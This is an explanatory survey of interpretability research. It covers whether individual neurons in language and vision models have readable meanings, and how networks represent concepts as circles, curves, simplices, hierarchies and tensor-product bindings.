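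Cammarata also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, while 99–100% were in the retrained version. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specific ones. They were not the most jumbled, as they should have been if a shortage of neurons forced networks to combine unrelated things in one neuron.

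The size comparison is better evidence than the retraining experiment. Retraining produced a different network, so its readable neurons show that jumbled neurons are avoidable but don't show what caused them in the original. In both experiments, a researcher with a thesis to defend judged whether the neurons were readable, though Cammarata has put the network online for others to browse.

Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixtures arise through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that, as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and they too had come to detect related things.

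Neurons would still be polysemantic under this explanation. One that is active for both "Riyadh" and "do it yourself" would be ambiguous to anyone who saw only its activation. But its meanings would share a common history, so researchers who knew some of them could look for the rest. Superposition instead predicts that a neuron's meanings are unrelated, so knowing one doesn't help researchers find the others. Cammarata considers the reason things share a neuron much more important than the number of things that share it.

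### How few neurons matter

Whether people can name neurons is partly a matter of taste. Whether a few neurons are enough to produce a behaviour is easier to measure. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did so for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the model's preference for "are" over "is" (or the equivalent for other verbs), kept the highest-scoring ones, and set the rest to their average activations. They then measured

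$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average gap in logits between the right and the wrong verb form. $M$ is the full model, $C$ the model with only the chosen neurons intact, and $\varnothing$ the model with every neuron at its average. If the gaps were 4, 3.7 and 1, faithfulness would be 2.7/3, or 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the chosen neurons and keeps the rest. It should be close to zero, because otherwise the neurons outside the circuit can do the task too.

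About 200 neurons gave almost perfect scores on both measures, counting a neuron separately at each token position. The whole model has about 459,000 neurons. Circuits made of SAE entries were no smaller than this, although earlier work had found them far smaller than circuits made of the model's own units.

Arora and colleagues attribute the old gap to two choices. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after the neurons' output vectors were added together, instead of the neurons' activations. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, where no individual coordinate is privileged. Switching to the activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better scoring method closed the rest of the gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages derivatives at several points between a neuron's activation on one sentence and its activation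 on a contrasting one. Its replacement, RelP, holds parts of the nonlinear operations constant, much as the R-lens does, and needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten.

However, the task is narrow. The sentences follow four templates, and $m$ compares two forms of one verb, so anything the model computes about the rest of the sentence largely cancels out.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata), which Goodfire published in November 2026, tested next-token prediction in general on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. In this one, a shared expert also processes every token. In each layer, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) and set the others to zero. The loss, which measures how badly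 the model predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

A reply followed within three weeks. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. In Gemma 3, Google's open family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The number rose in every family of dense models, which are models without a router:

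| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The 7.8% figure also leaves out the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. Counting its neurons, which all stay active, raises the share to about 18%. (This fits a shared expert of 512 neurons, since 832 is 18% of 4,608.) Ranking all the neurons together, including those in the shared expert, lowers the required share to 12%. So the original result holds in a weaker form for this model, and dense models need a much larger share.

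inneratom-ai raises a subtler problem with the experts. Their neurons look selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the selectivity there came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends less on which token it receives.

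A small share of active neurons suggests that each neuron has a specialised role, but how much someone would have to read to account for a prediction depends on the number of active neurons. Nobody could follow an explanation made up of 286,000 labelled neurons per token. We also can't tell from either figure whether the labels would be right, because a neuron can be rarely active and still make no sense to a person.

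### Whether descriptions predict activations

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In small samples restricted to strong activations, Cammarata estimates that around 97% of the halves aren't arbitrary mixtures.

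Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single concept. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditing tool also reported unrelated functions for this neuron, but it had used only the preceding words, and the next word in those texts was often "boat".

That correction makes sense, but people who keep looking until they find a theme can also find one that isn't there. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that people found patterns even for random directions in BERT. A convincing label for strong activations therefore needs a further test.

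Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, though the passages used for comparison were random. If the description is "Colorado", a random passage is easy to rule out, and a passage about Utah would be a better test. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

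In the most demanding test, the second model used the description to predict a neuron's activation on each token in passages where the neuron was strongly active. Replacing the real activations with these predictions undid 73% of what the researchers considered the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. Because this test measures the description's effect on the model's performance, a description that is merely plausible is less likely to score well.

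The same paper counts a neuron's meanings by function. The researchers traced which components drive a neuron and which later components use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Weighting modes by effect is reasonable for understanding typical behaviour, but someone looking for hidden dangers may need to find the rare ones. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

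Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar dependence on activation strength when they tested how well one could tell a neuron's activating passages apart from those of other units. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored about as well as the entries of a transcoder (a dictionary trained to imitate an MLP layer) on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on samples from the whole range of activations.

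Readable neurons also have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their J-lens readouts, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled data. Their outputs worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

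### Dictionaries that rediscover neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of their dictionary entries were near-copies of neurons. They count an entry as a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. If neurons were the wrong units, a good dictionary should mostly replace them.

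In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, the share of such entries in the dictionary ranged from 6% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter one. They were active much more often than other entries, so they accounted for 58% to 83% of all activations. Early layers had few of them, perhaps because neurons there are more polysemantic.

Neuron features also help explain why dictionaries differ between runs. In a transcoder with about 32,000 entries, roughly 8,100 were neuron features, and 7,600 of these reappeared in a second run. Of the remaining 24,000 or so, only about 2,200 reappeared. The other entries also stayed closer to their random starting values. Much of what is reproducible in these dictionaries was therefore already available in the model without a dictionary.

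This doesn't prove that the neurons are meaningful. An MLP layer's output is a sum of its neurons' outputs, so copying the most important neurons should approximate it whatever they represent. In another experiment, replacing an MLP layer with only its strongest neurons and a linear correction kept the model's predictions closer to the original than replacing it with a transcoder did, even though the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders learn apparently improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

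Transcoders did much better than neurons on specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the neuron and the transcoder entry that best distinguished texts with the phrase from texts without it. The chosen neurons had an average score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the target phrase was the strongest activator for close to 0% of these neurons, compared with 75.6% of the transcoder entries. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. Dense models may represent such phrases as combinations of neurons, or may not represent each phrase as a whole at all.

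### Where compression might occur

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides could be partly right. On this view, a well-trained model near its full capacity uses superposition to fit extra features into the residual stream, but not into its MLP neurons. The stream needs compression far more, because the neurons that add to it greatly outnumber its dimensions. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites work by Goodfire, which used a method called VPD to break a model's weights into components and found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP layers.

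Adler and Shavit's theorem allows $n$ neurons to compute many more than $n$ features, but it sets a limit and doesn't predict that training will approach it. The VPD result is only as reliable as the method's description of what the MLP layers do. Even if Linsefors is right, individual neurons might not be readable, because ten features could be spread across ten neurons with each neuron contributing to several features.

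A model seems to store more facts than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The representation is therefore distributed, but the choice of neurons isn't arbitrary, as it is when a network represents cars using neurons that also detect dogs. Models could store many facts this way by reusing neurons in different combinations, just as a small vocabulary can form many sentences.

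### What would settle the dispute

The first critics responded to Cammarata's essay before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the work was interesting but didn't significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field.

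Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because one could label every neuron with its typical inputs or outputs without knowing how the neurons jointly produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that the finding is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the optimistic answer, but some of the supporting evidence comes from elsewhere. Arora and colleagues work at the research organisation Transluce and at Stanford, and the studies by Shone and Dunlap and by Shabalin and Piotrowski came out of Anthropic and its fellows programme.

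A blind labelling study would test the 90% claim directly, and inneratom-ai plans some kind of labelling study. Ideally, the raters wouldn't know whether they were looking at a neuron, a dictionary entry or a random direction. They would see both weak and strong activations, and would have to distinguish passages that activate the unit from closely related ones that don't. If random directions scored nearly as well as neurons, the neurons' scores would be weak evidence that they have readable meanings.

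The text used to test an explanation matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues for testing explanations where models might do something unexpected, such as on gibberish, jailbreaks, odd tokens that trigger strange behaviour, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. A description that predicts a neuron's activations in ordinary web text but fails on a jailbreak would be little use for safety. testingthewaters also suggests checking whether the explanation predicts behaviour any better than a baseline of just reading the prompt.

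Simulation could also be applied to many neurons at once. If descriptions capture what neurons contribute, replacing a whole layer's activations with values predicted from the descriptions, and then doing the same for several layers, should not ruin the model's predictions. Small errors might cancel out, or they might accumulate until the model fails, which would mean that the descriptions omit details the computation depends on.

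None of these tests would rule out superposition, because a neuron with a clear label could also combine with other neurons to represent an unrelated concept. To look for such combinations, researchers could choose a concept that later layers are known to use, such as the language of a passage, and find the smallest set of neurons whose removal stops those layers from using it. If Cammarata's account is right, most of those neurons should have labels related to language. If the older account is right, many should have unrelated labels, but later neurons should still respond to the combination. InceptionV1's car circuit seemed to be an example of this, and running the same search in a range of language models would show whether real examples exist.

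## Concepts stored as curves, shapes and combinations

A direction, a dictionary entry and a neuron each supply a single number. This works well for representing how French a text is, but badly for the day of the week. If Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7, the two are as far apart as days can be, even though they are adjacent. Counts from 1 to 150 fit on a line, but distinguishing 41 from 42 then requires a very long line or very precise activations. A hierarchy has to place Tokyo in both Japan and Asia, and a description of a scene has to record which object is red. Networks can represent such concepts by using several dimensions together.

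### When several numbers make one feature

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the possible inputs. The difficulty is deciding when such a list is one feature and when it is several features side by side. They call a feature reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that satisfy either of these equations:

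$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b), \qquad p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

The first equation holds when $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent. Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of places as an example. The second holds when $b$ is zero for a separate share $w$ of the inputs, as when each dog breed has its own coordinate and only one coordinate is non-zero at a time. A feature is irreducible if neither equation holds under any rotation.

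A circle is irreducible because its coordinates aren't independent (each horizontal coordinate allows at most two vertical ones) and no straight line contains more than two of its points. A circle is also a simple example of a manifold, a shape that looks like a line, a flat sheet or a higher-dimensional equivalent up close. It is one-dimensional in that a single angle locates any point on it, but drawing it takes two dimensions. Engels and colleagues don't regard circles as evidence against all forms of the linear representation hypothesis, because a linear map can still pick out the plane that contains the circle.

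Seven separate points on a circle are a harder case because a line can pass through two of them, which makes them reducible in the strict sense. Engels and colleagues therefore measure the degree of reducibility by how close to independent the coordinates can become under any rotation, and by how many of the points can fit in a thin straight band.

### Days of the week on a circle

We can number the days from $k = 0$ for Monday to $k = 6$ for Sunday and place day $k$ at $(\cos 2\pi k/7,\ \sin 2\pi k/7)$.

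| Day | Angle | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) |

Sunday is now as close to Monday as Tuesday is. A probe that reads only the first coordinate confuses Tuesday with Sunday, so both are needed. Going forward two days means rotating by 102.9°, which a fixed matrix can do. Applied to Saturday, it gives Monday:

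$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.22 & -0.97 \\ 0.97 & -0.22 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.22 \\ -0.97 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Engels and colleagues found such circles without searching specifically for days of the week. A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many overlapping dictionary entries, so the researchers grouped entries that pointed in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of the groups formed circles for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups ranked by irreducibility, these came 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers could not say why they found so few other interpretable multi-dimensional features.

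They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 has a circle of days but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, so the circle isn't enough to do the arithmetic. Mistral 7B answered 31 and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and both did much better on months. In these two models, they moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

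The models therefore get the starting day from the circle, but they don't necessarily add by moving around it. Feucht and colleagues (2026) later reported that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts.

### Seven points or a continuous ring

If the ring is continuous, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should represent a time between them, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the seven days' average activations and found that a model's output changed smoothly as they steered its activations along the curve.

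Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested both results in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered close to the output, where a gradual change in the activation almost automatically produces a gradual change in the probabilities. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also found that small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28 least at the seven days and along lines running outwards from them, like the spokes of a wheel.

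They then checked whether the model stored anything between the days on the ring. In sentences giving a clock time and a day, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. The time shifted the activation round the ring by at most 6.3°, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along an early–late direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

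Sentences that left the day uncertain didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved along the line from one day to the centre, rather than towards the other day. In web text, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days in the same way, and subtracting that shared shift left seven clusters.

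This is good evidence that the points between the days are mostly an artefact of drawing a curve through them. The sensitivity measurements are weaker evidence, because low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model normally produces, and because the scores for weekday words account for some of the pattern. Weekdays are also one of the least favourable tests of continuity, since there are only seven.

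### Counting characters along a curve

The number of characters in a line of text is a better example of a finely graded quantity. To break text at a fixed line width, a model must know how many characters the current line has, how many it can hold and how long the next word is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this.

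The average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. The averages therefore did not lie along a single "count" direction, even though a linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the character count. Ten dictionary entries covered the curve in overlapping pieces. For example, one was active at about 35–55 characters and another at about 45–65.

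A straight line would be awkward for two reasons. Keeping 150 counts equally far apart on a line from the origin would make the last vector about 150 times as long as the first, and layer normalisation would remove most of the differences in length. A line also makes two quantities hard to compare. An attention head scores a pair of positions with a dot product, and if the count $i$ and the line width $k$ were single numbers, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$, which just keeps rising. Suppose instead that both are angles on a circle and the head rotates one of them by a fixed offset $\varepsilon$. The score is then

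$$\cos\big(\omega(k - \varepsilon - i)\big)$$

where $\omega$ is the angle per character. If the line holds 50 characters and the offset is 5, the score peaks at 45 characters.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do something similar with the more complicated curve. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together can. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't.

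Removing the six-dimensional subspace affected Haiku's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within that subspace with the average for another count also changed whether the model broke the line. Both results show that Haiku uses the subspace. The evidence for a continuous curve is stronger than for weekdays because real text contains every whole-number count along the curve, but nobody seems to have repeated the sensitivity test for these counts.

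Dictionary entries can describe the same mechanism, but the description then involves many small pieces and their interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The entries are also easy to mislabel. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports entries in open models that respond to a limited range of positions, and finds that automatic labels often miss their role in counting. The curve is a simpler description if someone already suspects that the model is counting characters. When nobody knows how to put a concept on an axis, the dictionary may be the only practical place to start.

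### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Sometimes a network has to represent how likely each of several possibilities is. Suppose a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit, and a reader starts at an unknown point. The reader's belief consists of three probabilities, one each for the next symbol being the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit. It starts at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If the reader then sees 1 followed by 0, it becomes (½, ½, 0), and if the reader instead sees 0 followed by 1, it becomes (0, 0, 1). All three beliefs give a 50% chance that the next symbol is 0, but they give different probabilities for the symbols after that.

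In general, if $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of producing symbol $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, then the belief after reading $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to one. With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The equivalent shape for any number of states is a simplex.

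In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a source whose reachable beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. A linear regression from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct beliefs reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression mapped everything to the centre, so it couldn't have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

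For another source, many different beliefs gave the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the transformer's representations followed the distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they followed the distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). But the regression worked only on all the layers together, apparently because the last layer had lost distinctions that no longer affected the next symbol.

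A regression shows that the beliefs can be read linearly from the activations, but it doesn't show that the transformer updates them as the formula does. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines the intermediate steps. Between the attention heads and the MLP layer, the activations form a different fractal, which doesn't match the correct beliefs. The attention heads build this fractal by adding up contributions from earlier tokens, with less weight on more distant ones. The final layer's output matches the correct beliefs.

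Artificial sources are much simpler than English, so *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) had a Gemma model write ordinary prose while steering it at each token along one of eight unrelated dictionary directions. The active direction usually stayed the same, and when it changed, it moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew the whole procedure. The transformer's activations accounted for 49% of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs. But a control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, accounted for 41%, so most of the result didn't depend on learning the ring.

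Jerpelea also asked whether the eight states themselves lay on a ring. At first they seemed to, but the activations just after a switch still contained traces of the previous state, which was always a neighbour. To remove these traces, Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, and the ring was no longer visible in the two main directions of variation. A fitted circle still explained 38% of the variance between the states, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the controls, the true order had no such advantage. Concepts can therefore be arranged in a circle solely because of which ones follow one another, which may partly explain why weekdays form one.

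Evidence for belief simplices in ordinary language models is still weak. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups of dictionary entries whose activations seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron. In five groups, position within the shape predicted the model's output better than any single entry did on at least some samples. Only one of the five, apparently about grammatical person, also had a high steering score. Its predictive advantage held only near the corners, whereas real mixtures of possibilities should matter most in the interior. Steering with randomly assembled groups worked about as well as steering with most of the real ones, and Levinson regards the results as preliminary.

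### Hierarchies

Directions could represent a hierarchy of concepts if each level had its own direction. For example, if the first coordinate means "animal", then "bird" could be at (1, 1) and "mammal" at (1, −1). Changing a bird into a mammal adds (0, −2), which is perpendicular to the animal direction, so the result is still an animal. Park and colleagues (2025) derived this kind of perpendicularity and reported it in language models' unembedding vectors. Perpendicularity alone is fairly weak evidence that models represent hierarchies this way, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

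*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studied the intermediate layers, where it could include names longer than one token. It used sentences such as "Tokyo is part of Japan" to compute a linear map from the activation for the smaller category to the later activation for the larger one. Inverting the map gave a direction for "part of Japan". The paper tested the method on branches of the hierarchy not used to fit it.

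In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent category 75% of the time, averaged over places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Adding and subtracting them made a chosen new parent more likely than the old one 56% of the time, while random directions of the same length almost never did. The gap was much wider for organisms in Qwen3 14B, where the directions identified the right parent 80% of the time but adding and subtracting them worked only 12% of the time.

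If the model uses a connected hierarchy, changing Tokyo's country in the model from Japan to France should also change its continent from Asia to Europe. In one case, the researchers changed Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco, and the model then also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. In Llama, for places whose country, region and continent all had to change, the edit succeeded 30% of the time for the country, 56% for the region and 63% for the continent. Because the country changed least often, the effect probably doesn't spread from country to region to continent one step at a time. Instead, the direction for "part of Morocco" may include some of the direction for Africa.

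### Keeping the red square apart from the blue circle

If a network represents a scene by adding vectors for the concepts in it, "red square, blue circle" and "blue square, red circle" come out the same:

$$\text{red} + \text{square} + \text{blue} + \text{circle} = \text{blue} + \text{square} + \text{red} + \text{circle}$$

Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. It also arises with word order, since "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words. A network could use a separate direction for each combination, but it would need 10,000 directions for 100 colours and 100 shapes, and it would have no direction for a purple hexagon if it had never seen one.

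Some small recurrent networks instead mark a token's position by the magnitude of its vector. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports this in the smallest networks trained to memorise and repeat a sequence of tokens. In a much simplified version, A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and each later position is ten times smaller, so the sequence B, A, C becomes 2.13. To read the second letter, one must first find the 2 and subtract it, which no single linear probe can do. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations" because one has to peel off the layers. They are a limited counterexample to the claim that networks store everything linearly, since larger networks stored each position in its own linear subspace.

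Tensor products offer a more general solution, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. The network has one vector for each filler, such as a colour, and one for each role, such as the object that has the colour. It binds a filler to a role by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and then adds up the results. Let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), square (1, 1) and circle (1, −1). The two scenes are now different:

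$$\text{red}\otimes\text{square} + \text{blue}\otimes\text{circle} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{blue}\otimes\text{square} + \text{red}\otimes\text{circle} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the matrix by the square's vector and dividing by two gives the colour of the square. The result is (1, 0), or red, for the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, for the second. This works even though no individual entry of either matrix means "red" or "square". The scheme needs only 200 vectors for 100 colours and 100 shapes, and the same vectors can represent combinations that have never occurred.

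McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks end up with this structure without anyone designing it in. They chose a set of fillers and roles and fitted the formula

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

to a network's activations, where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the vectors for each filler and its role. They then replaced the real activations with the formula's output and checked whether the network still gave the right answer.

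In recurrent networks that reversed lists of letters, the replacement worked at least 99.98% of the time when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. It failed when every letter had the same role, as expected, because that leaves out the order needed to reverse the list. Using one role for all the letters worked well in networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

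The researchers then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They replaced the activations for almost the entire question, at every layer, and accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. The formula also let them edit the structure of a sentence. When they subtracted "polite" in the role of the object's adjective and added it in the role of the subject's adjective, the model answered as if the adjective had moved. Edits that moved adjectives worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90%.

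McCoy and colleagues also left some combinations out when fitting the formula, to rule out the possibility that each combination has its own direction. In most of the small networks, and in language models' activations at the end of a list or sentence, the formula predicted the missing combinations much better than it could have if each were stored separately.

The experiments show that GPT-OSS's activations have a form that tensor products can match, but not that the model computes tensor products. The researchers also had to supply the roles, and the roles that worked best for GPT-OSS were specific to each task. The test sentences followed a simple artificial grammar. A set of roles that works may also contain more information than the set the model uses, because roles based on an item's position from both ends will fit whenever roles based on its position from one end do.

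### Shared geometry and disordered internals

Different networks may arrange concepts in the same way because the arrangement comes from the world and not from the accidents of training. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis, which *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) summarises as the claim that models approach a shared ideal representation as they grow. Huh and colleagues checked whether inputs that were close together in one network were also close together in another. Better language models matched vision models more closely, even though one kind had learned from text and the other from images. But the similarity score reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

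In a later test, Jha and colleagues (2025) learned to translate text vectors from one model's space into another's without any matched pairs of vectors, which could hardly work if the spaces had unrelated shapes. Sakata and colleagues found similar shapes within single models. Places, people and organisms occupied different subspaces, but the shapes of their hierarchies were much closer to each other than to those of ordinary text or random vectors.

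Shared training data could explain much of this without assuming an ideal representation. In Jerpelea's experiment, two models learned about the same eight states, but only the one trained on text that moved between neighbouring states arranged them in a ring. Models trained on similar text should therefore arrange concepts similarly, whether or not the text describes the world accurately.

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) argue that a network can produce good outputs even when its internal representation is badly organised. They studied small networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so that each network draws one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site bred new networks from the ones that drew them. The researchers trained other networks with gradient descent to draw the same pictures. In a Picbreeder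 network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, which drew practically the same skull, changing single weights distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. The researchers call the trained network's representation fractured, because it computes related parts of the picture separately, and entangled, because parts that should vary independently affect each other.

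A network that draws one picture can do so without learning that mouths can open, whereas a language model has to handle the same concept in many contexts. The experiment therefore proves that identical outputs don't guarantee orderly internals, but it provides little evidence about how disordered large models are. There are signs of order, such as the edits to GPT-OSS that moved an adjective from one noun to another. There are also possible signs of fracture. Sonthalia and colleagues compared the directions in image models that correspond to the change from two to three across settings such as handwritten digits and raised fingers. The directions aligned better than chance in fewer than half of the tests.

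The two claims rest on different measurements, so they conflict less than they seem to. Huh and colleagues compared which inputs a network represents as similar, while Kumar and colleagues examined what happens when a weight changes. Two networks could both represent three fingers as more similar to four than to nine, and the digit 3 as more similar to 4 than to 9, even if only one of them uses the same direction for both comparisons. A similarity score might not distinguish the two networks, but adding the direction for "one more finger" to the activation for a handwritten 3 would.

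## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

We can know how a network encodes its concepts without knowing which algorithm it runs on them. It isn't even obvious what it means to run an algorithm. Philosophers argued about this long before anyone could look inside a language model, and interpretability researchers now face the same main difficulty.

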